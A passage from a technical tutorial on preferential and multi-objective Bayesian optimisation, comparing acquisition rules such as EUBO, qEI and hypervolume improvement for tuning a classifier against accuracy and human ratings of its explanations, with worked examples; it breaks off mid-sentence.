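Erarslan and colleagues allow for ties: the rater declares one when the perceived gap is smaller than a threshold $\gamma$, called the just-noticeable difference. With a true gap of 1, $\sigma = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the rater picks the better option 64% of the time, declares a tie 22% of the time and picks the worse option 14% of the time. The software estimates $\gamma$ along with the scores. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) presents a common framework that covers both such limits of discernibility and people with several conflicting aims.

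When the rater picks the best of several options, the same reasoning gives the probability that the winner's perceived score exceeded all the others. Findings differ on whether larger sets help. Siivola and colleagues found no clear difference between sets of two and sets of six in simulations, and found that a full ranking added less than a better rule for choosing the options did. *qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports a substantial benefit from showing four options instead of two, and a smaller, less consistent one from showing six.

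Much of the disagreement may arise because Siivola and colleagues measured progress per option evaluated, whereas Astudillo and colleagues measured it per question. A question with four options uses twice as many options as a pair, so larger sets are attractive when options are easy to make and the rater's answers are scarce. When each new classifier takes ten minutes to train, progress per option is the more relevant measure.

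### Choosing the next pair

Brochu and colleagues called their interface a preference gallery. Its first option was the one with the highest predicted mean among those already shown, and its second was the one with the largest expected improvement over the first. González, Dai and colleagues (2017) objected in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* that this rule is greedy and may lead to too many questions about options near an early favourite.

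González and colleagues instead model the winner of each duel between two configurations. Their Gaussian process takes both configurations as input and predicts the probability that the first beats the second. Averaging that probability over all possible opponents gives a configuration's soft-Copeland score, and the configuration with the highest score is the predicted optimum. If latent scores exist, this is also the configuration with the highest latent score.

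González and colleagues separate two kinds of uncertainty about a duel. If two options are equally good, the outcome remains a coin toss however often the rater answers, so a rule that seeks unpredictable outcomes could choose the same pair forever. Choosing pairs for which the model is unsure of the win probability is more useful, because further answers can reduce that uncertainty. They also propose a version of expected improvement for duels and a rule based on Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible preference function at random from the model and enters that function's winner in the next duel. The draws differ widely at first, so the search explores, and as they come to agree it concentrates on the best region.

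A model of duels takes the settings of both options as input, so three settings become six inputs, and the soft-Copeland score requires averaging over the whole space of opponents. Astudillo and colleagues consider this intractable even for a moderate number of settings.

#### Expected utility of the best option

The rule that many recent methods use or compare themselves with goes back to the single latent score. It selects the pair with the highest expected utility of the best option, or EUBO:

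$$\text{EUBO}(x_1, x_2) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\{f(x_1), f(x_2)\}\right]$$

Zhiyuan Jerry Lin and colleagues introduced it in 2022 for comparisons between hypothetical outcomes, and Astudillo and colleagues adapted it to comparisons between configurations. They call the version for $q$ options qEUBO. For a pair with normal predictions there is a closed formula. If $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_2$ and $s$ is the standard deviation of the gap, then

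$$\text{EUBO} = \mu_2 + \delta\,\Phi(\delta/s) + s\,\varphi(\delta/s)$$

with $\varphi$ also as in expected improvement. Suppose the model makes independent predictions for three configurations. A has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, B has 0.9 and 0.1, and C has 0.6 and 0.8.

| Pair | $\delta$ | $s$ | EUBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.1 | 0.14 | 1.02 |
| A and C | 0.4 | 0.81 | 1.16 |
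| B and C | 0.3 | 0.81 | 1.09 |

The rater sees A and C. C is probably worse than A, but it could be much better, and if it isn't, the experimenter still has A. Comparing A with B would settle a difference too small to matter much. The formula also makes near-duplicates less likely to be shown together, because highly correlated scores make $s$ small.

Brochu's rule would choose A and C too. The rules would choose differently if there were two untried options, each with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.8. EUBO would show those two together, because they score 1.35 as a pair and A with either of them scores only 1.27. A preference gallery would always include A.

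The argument for EUBO resembles Frazier's thought experiment for expected improvement. It assumes that the experimenter can ask one more question, that the rater makes no errors, and that the experimenter must then keep one configuration. Keeping the winner gives an expected score equal to the pair's EUBO. The answer may make a configuration outside the pair look better than the winner. But the two configurations the experimenter would keep, one for each possible answer, form a pair whose EUBO is at least as high as the expected score from keeping them. So no question can give a higher expected score than comparing the pair with the highest EUBO.

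Astudillo and colleagues extend this result to raters who make errors. In the logistic model with noise level $\lambda$, a rater picks the better of two options 73% of the time when their scores differ by $\lambda$. The expected result after EUBO's question is at most $0.28\lambda$ below what the best question would achieve with an error-free rater. When the rater chooses among four options, the limit is about $0.60\lambda$. Like expected improvement, EUBO optimises only one question ahead.

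#### Why ordinary expected improvement can stall

Preferential optimisation commonly uses qEI, a batch version of expected improvement that values a set of options by how far the best of them is likely to exceed the current favourite. This works well with ratings, because remeasuring a configuration whose score is already known can't produce an improvement. With comparisons, however, the favourite is also useful as a reference for judging other options.

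Suppose A's score is known to be exactly 1.0, and a fourth configuration, D, has the same prediction as C. The qEI value is 0.29 for the pair C and D and 0.16 for A and C, so the rater compares C with D. The answer shows whether C or D is better but doesn't test either against A. EUBO is higher for A and C, at 1.16, than for C and D, at 1.05. Astudillo and colleagues prove that for some problems, the gap to the best option does not shrink to zero under qEI, however many comparisons the rater makes.

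They also tested the rules on six problems with four to seven settings. A computer gave every answer, although two of the scoring functions were based on human data, one on preferences among 100 kinds of sushi and the other on 100 judgements of which animation looked more like fire. When each question compared two options, qEUBO beat all its rivals on every problem except car-cabin design. Each run began with 16 to 28 random questions and continued for 150 more. qEI and qEUBO did about equally well in the early rounds, so someone who can answer only 20 questions may notice little difference between them.

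### What the regret bound guarantees

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, prove a limit on how much a search can lose along the way. Their measure is cumulative regret, which adds up how far each configuration tried falls short of the best one, $x^*$:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(f(x^*) - f(x_t)\right)$$

The POP-BO algorithm keeps every sufficiently smooth function that explains the answers nearly as well as the best-fitting one. For each candidate, it finds the largest lead over the previous configuration that any of these functions gives. It then shows the rater the candidate with the largest such lead next to the previous configuration. The upper confidence bound is based on the same optimism.

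For $d$ settings and the kernel given in the background section, the bound holds with any chosen probability below 1 and has the form

$$R_T = O\left(T^{3/4} (\log T)^{3(d+1)/4}\right)$$

This bound grows more slowly than $T$, so the average shortfall per question must eventually shrink towards zero. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound on the average takes 16 times as many comparisons. The corresponding bound for numerical scores grows roughly as $T^{1/2}$, so halving the bound on the average takes only four times as many scores. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to comparisons containing less information. The difference may partly reflect the method of proof, because *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025) has since presented bounds that it describes as near-optimal.

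The guarantee is of no practical use for a short search. With three settings, the bound on the average shortfall after $T$ comparisons is proportional to $(\log T)^3 / T^{1/4}$, which rises until $T$ reaches about 163,000. This is a limitation of the theorem, and the algorithm itself may need fewer comparisons.

The theorem also assumes that the settings lie in a closed, bounded range, that the latent score is one fixed function of limited roughness, and that the rater's choices follow the logistic model. It therefore does not cover a rater whose preferences change or are circular. Erarslan and colleagues point out that the published software needs direct measurements of the objective to set some of its parameters, and these are unavailable when the only data are comparisons.

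Astudillo and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall of qEUBO's final recommendation after $n$ questions shrinks faster than $1/n$. The proof requires a finite list of options and further conditions, which hold, for example, if no two options are closer than some minimum gap. The result covers only the final recommendation, which is what matters in tuning a classifier, since nobody has to use the poor classifiers tried along the way. Cumulative regret matters more when the rater has to experience each trial, as in finding a comfortable room temperature.

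The same difference appeared when Xu and colleagues tested both methods on 30 random functions with simulated answers. The recommendations from qEUBO were slightly better than POP-BO's default ones, but qEUBO's cumulative regret was more than 2.5 times as high.

### When each option is costly to make

EUBO usually proposes two new configurations per question. That suits pictures that a computer renders instantly, but for a classifier it means two training runs. Erarslan and colleagues account separately for the resources needed to produce an option and those needed to judge it. Suppose training takes ten minutes, a comparison takes five, and the rater and the computer don't work at the same time.

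| Question | Time per round | Five hours allow |
|---|---|---|
| Two new options | 25 min | 24 new classifiers, 12 comparisons |
| One new option against the previous one | 15 min | 20 new classifiers, 20 comparisons |
| One new option against five stored ones | 35 min | 8 new classifiers, 40 comparisons |

They ran EUBO in all three ways on simulated problems. Comparing two new options worked best when production cost almost nothing, though using a single new option often did nearly as well. When the two costs were similar, comparing one new option with the previous one was consistently best. When production made up most of the cost, comparing each new option with five stored ones was clearly best, and comparing two new options was worst.

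Shao and colleagues seem to find the opposite. On 11 simulated problems with 5 to 20 settings, reusing the previous configuration did significantly worse than standard EUBO on seven and significantly better on none. But they gave every method 50 questions and didn't count the work of making new configurations, so standard EUBO could try about twice as many. Their own remedy for disconnected comparisons still uses new pairs but changes how the model is fitted. It pulls poorly determined scores towards the prior mean without changing the formula for their uncertainty, and it applies only when the model is confident about recent answers. In the main test, it improved the final result by 10% to 24% on five problems and made no significant difference on the other six.

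Erarslan and colleagues' full method, Consecutive PBO, always compares the new option with the previous one and allows ties. It selects the option whose comparison is expected to give the most information about the highest achievable score. This tends to favour options whose scores differ from the previous one's by about the rater's threshold, because a much smaller difference would almost certainly give a tie and a much larger one an obvious winner.

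In simulations with 30 runs on each of seven problems, Consecutive PBO recommended better configurations on average than EUBO did when EUBO also had to reuse the previous option. The advantage was statistically significant on six of the seven problems. On Branin, a standard test function, the average shortfall was 0.020 for Consecutive PBO and 0.034 for EUBO, and they ordered random pairs correctly 90% and 69% of the time, respectively. However, the simulated rater declared ties by exactly the rule that Consecutive PBO assumes, and did so for 10% to 34% of random pairs. EUBO found better configurations than Consecutive PBO when the rater never declared a tie.

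The researchers also tried the method with people, in a laboratory that makes plant-based meat substitutes. Three operators with different levels of experience adjusted an extruder's temperature, water feed and screw speed. Each new sample took five to ten minutes to produce, and they had to judge it while it was warm, so they could compare it only with the previous one. Each operator completed 30 rounds, of which the first 15 followed a fixed plan, and declared two to four ties. All three were satisfied with the final product. Each then tried one to four times to beat it by hand and preferred none of the results. The trial shows that the method is workable, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show that the operators would have done worse with another method or on their own.

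A classifier's explanations don't change in storage, so they remain available for later comparisons. Erarslan and colleagues describe how to extend their method to several earlier options but haven't tested this extension.

### Searching many settings

*Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026) limits the search to configurations near a good one, because every extra setting multiplies the space to explore. Its simplest method, TuRPBO, picks challengers from a box around the current favourite. The box grows after several challengers in a row win and shrinks after several lose. Another method, PrefSQP, compares the current configuration with random neighbours, uses the answers to estimate the slope and curvature of the hidden score, and moves in the direction where the score should rise.

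All the tests used simulated answers, with ten runs per problem. The local methods did best on rugged problems with many settings. On two simulated walking robots, with 33 and 102 settings, TuRPBO reached the best final performance. Each run made ten comparisons per setting, or about 1,000 for the larger robot, after a warm start from 510 random trials. The local methods were less reliable without a good starting point. The global methods remained competitive on smooth problems with few settings, so there is little reason to search locally when tuning, for example, three settings of a classifier.

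Computing time may matter more when a person is waiting. On a problem with 32 settings, qEUBO took about 12 minutes of computation per run and TuRPBO about 9. A method based on skew Gaussian processes took more than two hours.

Projective preferential Bayesian optimisation, which Petrus Mikkola and colleagues proposed in 2020, gets more information from each answer. The rater moves along a line through the space of settings, for instance with a slider, and stops at the best point. That answer ranks the chosen point above every other point on the line, so Astudillo and colleagues describe it as equivalent to an infinite number of pairwise comparisons. The options have to appear as fast as the slider moves, which is possible for a photo filter but not for a classifier that has to be retrained at every position.

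### An expert tunes a robot

In *How to Capture Human Preference*, De Witte, Taets and colleagues (2025) used a human expert's comparisons to tune a real robot arm that pushed a block to a target. Four settings determined how quickly the arm's controller corrected different errors. In each run, the expert compared two random pairs of pushes and then 13 pairs that the algorithm chose, making 30 pushes in all. They tried three rules for choosing pairs, with three runs each. EUBO did best, and it had also done best among the most consistent methods in their simulations. One push with poor settings took about 20 seconds and ran out of time, while the best push after tuning took about 6 seconds.

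Ranking the three rules required a numerical measure of success. The expert had written a cost function that combined the push's duration, its distance from the target and its roughness, but the expert's choices during the experiments didn't match it. The researchers adjusted the weights until the pushes that the expert liked best also had the lowest costs. This raised the weight on accuracy about 21-fold and the weight on smoothness about 31-fold, both relative to the weight on duration. Even then, the expert sometimes preferred the push with the higher cost, mostly in comparisons that didn't involve the very best pushes. The ranking therefore rests on a measure that only partly matched the expert's preferences, and it is based on only three runs per rule.

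De Witte and colleagues then fitted one preference model to all the expert's comparisons and used its latent score as the objective for ordinary Bayesian optimisation. The robot could tune itself without further questions, and the expert's assessments of the resulting pushes matched the model's predictions. The learned score also penalised a slow push with a large correction at the end, which the written cost function had rated well. The researchers conclude that the learned score represents the expert's preferences better than the written cost function does. That is plausible, but the learned score was fitted to the same choices that exposed the written function's faults, so new comparisons would be a fairer test.

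The experiments also revealed practical faults that averages over simulated runs can hide. Some searches got stuck proposing the same extreme value for one setting, at the edge of its allowed range. A rule that always compared the current best option with a new one often selected a new option very similar to the current best, which limited exploration. De Witte and colleagues recommend letting the operator adjust the amount of exploration during the search, and measuring progress by the number of experiments instead of the number of comparisons.

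## Combining a human score with accuracy

Suppose a search has produced four classifiers.

| Configuration | Accuracy | Explanation rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 5 |
| B | 95% | 7 |
| C | 93% | 8 |
| D | 94% | 6 |

B beats D on both measures, so nobody who cares only about accuracy and the rating has a reason to choose D. One configuration Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. This comparison doesn't require knowing how much each objective matters (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018, *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization*). Dominated configurations can be discarded without losing anything (*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, 2026). The remaining configurations, A, B and C, form the Pareto front of this set.

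Choosing among those three requires a preference. Someone can state it before the search, as a weight, a threshold or an order of priority, or after the search has found the front. The table gives four ways to set up the problem and what each one selects here.

| Formulation | What someone must decide first | What it returns | Selection here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | How many rating points one percentage point of accuracy is worth | One configuration | B, at 0.75 rating points |
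| Accuracy threshold | The lowest acceptable accuracy | One configuration, or none | B, at 94% |
| Accuracy first | How small an accuracy difference counts as a tie | One configuration | A, at 1 percentage point |
| Pareto front | Nothing, although most search methods need some settings | A set to choose from | A, B and C |

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum multiplies accuracy by a weight $w$ and adds the rating. With accuracy in percentage points, $w$ is the number of rating points that one percentage point is worth. Moving from A to B loses two percentage points and gains two rating points, which is worthwhile if $w$ is below 1. Moving from B to C loses another two percentage points and gains one rating point, which is worthwhile if $w$ is below 0.5. B is the best choice for any weight between 0.5 and 1. A weighted sum suits someone who knows what $w$ should be and would apply the same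 value everywhere on both scales.

If the human score and accuracy are added with equal weights, the ranking depends on the units of accuracy. With accuracy as a fraction, the sums for A, B and C are 5.97, 7.95 and 8.93, so C ranks first. With accuracy in per cent, they are 102, 102 and 101, so C ranks last.

Rescaling each objective to run from 0 to 1 over the configurations tried so far solves the problem for A, B and C, but a useless configuration can then change the choice between them. With only these three, B wins with 1.17, against 1.00 for both A and C. If the search also includes a failed training run with 53% accuracy and a rating of 5, the accuracy scale stretches from 53% to 97%. This shrinks the differences in accuracy between the good classifiers, and C wins with 1.91, against 1.62 for B.

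A weighted sum can also miss part of the front. Emmerich and Deutz prove that its winner is always on the front if the weights are positive, but some points on the front may not win under any weights. Suppose B's rating were 6 instead of 7. No other configuration would dominate it, but it would beat A only if $w$ were below 0.5 and C only if $w$ were above 1, so no weight would select it. On a graph, B would lie below the straight line from A to C, and the front would bend inwards. As $w$ fell, the choice would jump from A to C, even for someone who would prefer B because they find a rating of 5 too low and 93% accuracy too low.

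Chebyshev scalarisation avoids this gap. It takes the best value of each objective, here 97% and 8, as an ideal point and scores each configuration by the larger of its two weighted shortfalls from that point. With equal weights, A's larger shortfall is 3 (in rating), C's is 4 (in accuracy) and B's is 2, even with the lower rating of 6, so B is chosen. Varying the weights can reach every point on the front, but for any given weights the configuration chosen still depends on the units.

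### An accuracy threshold

The second formulation maximises the rating among configurations that reach a minimum accuracy. It suits tasks where the minimum is a real requirement, such as one specified by a customer. Choosing the best qualifying configuration requires only the order of the ratings.

A common acquisition function for this problem multiplies the expected improvement in the rating by the probability of meeting the accuracy threshold. Suppose the threshold is 94% and the accuracy predictions for two candidates each have a standard deviation of one percentage point. The first candidate has an expected improvement of 0.6 and a predicted accuracy of 94.5%, so it has a 69% chance of passing and scores 0.41. The second has an expected improvement of 0.5 and a predicted accuracy of 96%, so it has a 98% chance of passing and scores 0.49, and the search tries it next. This calculation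 treats errors in the predicted rating and the predicted accuracy as independent.

Emmerich and Deutz warn that it can be hard to choose a threshold without knowing where the front lies. In the example, a threshold of 98% rules out every configuration, and one of 90% rules out none. The method can also return a dominated configuration, because it does not distinguish between two classifiers with the same rating, even if one is more accurate. Whole-number ratings make such ties likely, so breaking them by accuracy is sensible.

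A threshold can also make a tiny difference in accuracy decisive. A classifier with 93.9% accuracy and a rating of 9 ranks below one with 94.1% and a rating of 5. On 1,000 test images, an accuracy of 94% has a standard error of about 0.75 percentage points, so their order might well reverse on a different set of images.

### Accuracy first, with the rating as a tie-breaker

The third formulation is called lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) defines it as optimising the second objective among the optima of the first, and notes that the solution is Pareto optimal. In this strict form, the rating would almost never count. For example, a classifier with 97.0% accuracy and a rating of 5 would beat one with 96.9% accuracy and a rating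 of 9.

Practical versions therefore count small differences as ties. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) gives 0.01 as an example tolerance for objectives that range from 0 to 1. It describes the approach as a simple way to respect a user's priorities, but says that the tolerance is an extra parameter to set and that some objectives have no natural order of priority.

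Applying the tolerance to one pair at a time can produce a circle. Suppose the tolerance is one percentage point.

| Configuration | Accuracy | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| X | 96.0% | 5 |
| Y | 95.2% | 6 |
| Z | 94.4% | 7 |

X and Y are within one point of each other on accuracy, which counts as a tie, so Y wins on its higher human rating. Y and Z also tie, and Z wins on its rating. But X beats Z because it is 1.6 points more accurate, so the comparisons form a cycle. Measuring the one-point tolerance from the best accuracy found so far, 96.0%, removes the cycle. Only X and Y are within that tolerance, and Y wins on its rating. LexiFlow, a search algorithm described in *HyperTime* (2023), similarly compares configurations against targets that it updates as results come in.

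A tolerance measured from the best accuracy is a threshold that moves as the best accuracy changes. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead uses a fixed threshold and gives no credit for exceeding it. With a threshold of 94%, A, B and D all count as 94% accurate, and B is chosen for its higher rating. If no configuration reaches the threshold, as at 98%, this method still picks A, the most accurate one, whereas the strict threshold in the second formulation gives no answer.

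### Searching for the whole front

When nobody can state a preference in advance, the search can look for the front itself. It then needs a way to measure how good a set of configurations is. The usual measure is hypervolume. The experimenter fixes a reference point $r$, with an accuracy and a rating that are both poor. On a graph of rating against accuracy, each configuration $p$ dominates the rectangle between $r$ and its own position. The hypervolume of a set $P$ is the total area that these rectangles cover, counting overlaps once:

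$$\text{HV}(P) = \text{area}\left(\bigcup_{p \in P} [r, p]\right)$$

With three objectives, it is a volume.

Suppose the search has tried only A, at (0.97, 5), and B, at (0.95, 7), and the reference point is (0.90, 1). A's rectangle has an area of 0.07 × 4 = 0.28, and B's has an area of 0.05 × 6 = 0.30. Their overlap is 0.05 × 4 = 0.20, so the hypervolume is 0.28 + 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.38.

The hypervolume improvement of a new outcome $y$ is the area it would add:

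$$\text{HVI}(y \mid P) = \text{HV}(P \cup \{y\}) - \text{HV}(P)$$

C, at (0.93, 8), is a better addition than a new candidate E, at (0.96, 6.5). E adds a strip from 0.95 to 0.96 in accuracy and from 5 to 6.5 in rating, which has an area of 0.01 × 1.5 = 0.015. C adds an area of 0.03 × 1 = 0.030.

*RaMMOBO* (2026) stresses that such a measure should reward any improvement that comes at no cost to the other objective. Hypervolume improvement rewards every outcome that adds area. For example, if E's rating rose to 6.6, its gain would rise to 0.016. A basic Chebyshev score can stay the same when only the objective with the smaller shortfall improves, so many versions add a small weighted sum.

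The outcome of an untried configuration is uncertain, so the acquisition function averages the gain in hypervolume over the surrogate models' predictions. This average is called expected hypervolume improvement (EHVI), and it is the two-objective counterpart of expected improvement. Suppose a candidate is certain to have 93% accuracy and is equally likely to be rated 6 or 8. A rating of 8 adds 0.030 to the hypervolume and a rating of 6 adds nothing, so the EHVI is 0.015. Using the average rating of 7 would give zero, because B dominates that outcome.

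#### Uncertainty about past configurations

EHVI treats the measured front as exact. If B's rating of 7 was partly luck, the calculation uses the wrong front. Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy (2021) fix this in *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* by averaging over the possible fronts as well:

$$\text{NEHVI}(x) = \mathbb{E}_f\left[\text{HVI}\left(f(x) \mid P_f\right)\right]$$

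The software draws many plausible pairs of functions $f$ from the surrogate models, one for accuracy and one for the rating. For each pair, it looks up the values of all past configurations, finds which ones form the front $P_f$, and calculates how much area the candidate would add. It then averages these gains.

Suppose a candidate is certain to get 93% accuracy and a rating of 7, but B's true rating is equally likely to be 6 or 8. EHVI uses B's measured rating of 7 and gives the candidate no value. The noisy version finds that the candidate adds 0.030 if B's true rating is 6 and nothing if it is 8, and averages these to get 0.015. Each draw covers the candidate and the past configurations together, so if the candidate resembles B, the average accounts for their ratings' tendency to rise and fall together.

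On a test problem with noise equal to 5% of each objective's range, Daulton and colleagues found that EHVI chose trials in response to noise and produced a front with bunched points. Using the surrogate's predicted means instead of the measurements didn't prevent the bunching, but averaging over fronts did. The full name of their method is qNEHVI, where $q$ is the number of configurations chosen at once. Chandramouli and colleagues used it to tune their classifiers. Like expected improvement, qNEHVI is optimal only for the next step.

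#### Whether the whole front is worth finding

Jiang, Huang and Li (2026) argue in *Do We Really Need to Approach the Entire Pareto Front* that a search with few trials should look for one good trade-off, because only one configuration will be used in the end. They address problems with more than three objectives. Even with only three divisions per objective, covering the front takes 220 points for ten objectives, but only four for two. Their method judges a configuration by its straight-line distance from an ideal point, so the choice of units matters again.

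Their argument is stronger when people already know roughly which trade-off they want, because searching the whole front would then use ratings on regions those people would never choose. One alternative is to learn a utility function from people's choices between outcomes, but Ip, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) warn in *User Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* that a search guided only by that function can return dominated configurations.

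### How the rating scale steers the search

One advantage of hypervolume over a weighted sum is that it doesn't need an exchange rate between accuracy and ratings. Expressing accuracy as a percentage multiplies every area by 100, so the order of the candidates doesn't change. Any linear change to the rating scale also preserves the order, provided the reference point moves with it.

But like expected improvement, it assumes that equal steps on the rating scale are equally valuable. A second rater might rank all the explanations in the same order as the first but use the numbers differently.

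| First rater | 1 | 5 | 6.5 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Second rater** | 1 | 3 | 7 | 7.5 | 7.8 |

A is now at (0.97, 3) and B at (0.95, 7.5). The candidates' gains change as follows.

| Candidate | Gain, first rater | Gain, second rater |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0.01 × (6.5 − 5) = 0.015 | 0.01 × (7 − 3) = 0.040 |
| C | 0.03 × (8 − 7) = 0.030 | 0.03 × (7.8 − 7.5) = 0.009 |

The search now favours E. The Pareto front is the same for both raters because dominance depends only on order. Tu, Gandy and colleagues (2022) note in *Joint Entropy Search for Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* that, in general, changing the scale without changing the order leaves the front's configurations the same but can reverse hypervolume comparisons.

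Hypervolume therefore needs ratings with meaningful intervals between them. Chandramouli and colleagues recommend using a standard scale consistently, which helps limit drift but doesn't make the steps equal. The experimenter could check whether they are equal by asking the rater how much accuracy they would give up to gain each step.

Choosing the reference point is another value judgement. If its accuracy were 0.92 instead of 0.90, C's gain would fall to 0.010 while E's stayed at 0.015, so the search would choose E even with the original ratings. Tu and colleagues cite general guidance to place the reference point slightly below the worst possible value of each objective. For a classifier with ten breeds, that could mean about 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing. C's gain would then be 0.83 × 1 = 0.83, about 55 times E's, and the search would strongly favour anything that raised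 the top rating. A more sensible choice is the lowest accuracy that anyone would accept, so that configurations below it add nothing.

Entropy-based acquisition functions avoid some of these choices. They value a trial by how much it is expected to reveal about which configurations are on the front, what their outcomes are, or both. Tu and colleagues prove that relabelling an objective without changing its order does not change these values. The proof assumes that the relabelling also applies to the model's predictions. In practice, the software would fit a new Gaussian process to the second rater's numbers and get different predictions, so the search could still change. In some of Tu and colleagues' tests, other methods did better when the final choice had to come from configurations already tried. That restriction would be natural if the experimenter wanted explanations that the rater had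 seen.

#### When the data give only an order

The intervals between latent scores inferred from comparisons depend on the assumed model of the rater's errors, so calculating hypervolume from these scores would make the trade-off depend on that model too. The threshold formulation is simpler. The experimenter can restrict the comparisons to configurations that are likely to be accurate enough and use a rule such as EUBO to choose among them.

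*Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Astudillo, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different method for finding the whole front from comparisons. It extends Thompson sampling. For each question, the software draws random Chebyshev weights and two plausible sets of objective functions. It then finds the candidate that scores best under each set with those weights, and the rater compares the two candidates. The method models objectives that can be measured directly, such as accuracy, with ordinary Gaussian processes. The latent scores still have arbitrary units, so some parts of the front may get more questions than others. But the weights change with each question, so no single exchange rate between objectives determines the result.

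The method did best overall on six simulated problems, including one about adjusting a walking exoskeleton. An adapted version of EHVI consistently did worse, and the researchers show that it can fail to find the front however many queries it makes. qEI has the same weakness with a single objective. Their proof that the new method eventually finds the front covers a finite list of options and requires occasional comparisons with one fixed configuration.

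### When ratings cost more than accuracy

The standard procedure measures every objective for every configuration. That wastes effort when a computer can measure accuracy overnight but each rating takes a person's time. The two objectives can be measured separately because each has its own surrogate model, and the models can use different numbers of trials.

In the dog and cat task, the two measurements are only partly separable. A rater can't judge a classifier's explanations until someone has trained it, and measuring its accuracy then takes almost no extra work. But changing sigma, the blur setting, produces new explanations without retraining the classifier or changing its accuracy. The experimenter can therefore train one classifier and ask for ratings at several values of sigma, and the accuracy model doesn't include sigma.

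#### Putting cost into the acquisition function

One approach chooses a configuration and which objective to measure on it together. *Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization using Pareto-frontier Entropy* (2019) selects the pair that gives the most information about the Pareto front per unit of cost. In *Knowledge Gradient for Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Decoupled Evaluations*, Buckingham, Rojas Gonzalez and Branke (2023) value a measurement by its effect on the final choice. For each possible result of measuring an objective, their software updates the model and calculates how much the best predicted weighted sum would rise. It averages this rise over the possible results and many weights, then divides by the cost. If a rating would raise the predicted optimum by 0.012 and cost ten units, and an accuracy measurement would raise it by 0.003 and cost one, the search measures accuracy.

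In tests on two groups of 100 simulated problems, where one objective cost 1 to measure and the other cost 10, measuring the objectives separately gave better results than always measuring both. Averaging over many sets of weights was also much better than drawing one set at random each time, probably because some draws gave more weight to the expensive objective even when the model already predicted it well.

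These tests suited separate measurement, because the objective that took fewer resources to measure was always harder to learn. In one group of tests it changed more quickly from one configuration to the next, and in the other it was noisier. Human ratings take more resources to collect than accuracy measurements, and they are likely to be noisier too. If so, the search can't replace many ratings with accuracy measurements, and separate measurement may save less.

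Another approach uses the correlation between accuracy and the human rating. If the model's predictions for the two at a configuration have a correlation of $\rho$, learning the exact accuracy multiplies the standard deviation of the predicted rating by $\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$. This is a 40% reduction when $\rho = 0.8$, but only about 5% when $\rho = 0.3$.

Renganathan and Bachman (2026) apply this idea in *Learning What to Evaluate*, even when all measurements take the same resources. Their method measures the objectives that give the most information about the ones it skips. On a test problem with two objectives and six constraints, it used 692 measurements instead of 1,280. The method has less to offer when the only objectives are accuracy and a rating. The two give equal information about each other, so the basic rule can't choose between them. A version that allows for measurement noise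 would choose the less noisy one, usually accuracy. The method's theory also requires that no objective be ignored permanently, so the rater must still judge configurations from all over the space.

#### Screening on accuracy first

A simpler plan is to train many classifiers, discard the inaccurate ones and show the rater only the rest. Training 40 classifiers at ten minutes each takes less than seven hours. If 15 are accurate enough, the rater gives 540 marks instead of 1,440.

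A minimum accuracy threshold works best when the accuracy requirement is firm. Otherwise, it can discard a configuration whose explanations are good enough that people would have accepted slightly lower accuracy. It can also reject a good configuration by chance. If accuracy is normally distributed across training runs, with a mean of 94% and a standard deviation of one percentage point, a single run has a 16% chance of falling below a 93% threshold.

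A more serious problem arises if the first stage is a Bayesian optimisation of accuracy. Its trials will concentrate in the most accurate region, so the surviving classifiers may be similar to one another and may include none from the regions with the best explanations. Spreading the first trials evenly over the allowed ranges avoids this, but means training more poor classifiers.

Accuracy screening also cannot find a good value of sigma. If each classifier has only one arbitrary value, the rater may reject a good classifier because its pictures were badly segmented, so the experimenter should try two or three values for each classifier that passes the screen. The experimenter can also set the threshold a little below the real requirement and have the rater judge a few of the rejected classifiers. If their explanations are clearly better than those of the classifiers that passed, the screen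 is too strict.

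## How noisy ratings create false gains and false trade-offs

A search ends by selecting the configurations with the best scores, and some of those scores are high by luck. Suppose 20 configurations all have a true explanation rating of 5, and each mean rating has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The largest of 20 such errors averages 1.87 standard deviations, so the best observed rating averages about 5.9. The experimenter would see a gain of almost a point where there is none. Trying more configurations increases this selection bias. The best observed rating averages 5.6 with five configurations and 6.3 with 100.

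In most searches, some configurations really are better than others. If the true scores also vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best of 20 observed ratings averages 6.3, but the true score of that configuration averages only about 5.7. Half of the apparent gain is luck, though the search still found a configuration that is better than a typical one.

Accuracy has the same problem when the experimenter chooses a configuration by its score on a limited set of test images. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed tuning runs from seven published collections, looking for cases where the search had replaced a configuration with one that scored better during tuning but did worse on new data. They left out runs in which tuning brought almost no improvement. About 60% of the rest showed no such loss, but about 10% ended with a configuration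 worse than the first one tried. Small datasets and a single training-validation split made the problem worse.

Two Bayesian optimisation programs suffered a loss slightly more often than random search, but their losses were about a quarter smaller. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the surrogate model may smooth out some of the noise. A computer produced all the scores, so these figures may not carry over to human ratings.

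### Noise alone produces a Pareto front

Now give the 20 equally good configurations a measured accuracy too, with its own independent error, and sort them from most to least accurate. No other configuration can dominate the first. The second is undominated only if its rating is higher than the first one's, which has a probability of 1/2. In general, the $k$th is undominated only if it has the highest rating of the first $k$, which has a probability of $1/k$. The expected number of undominated configurations is therefore

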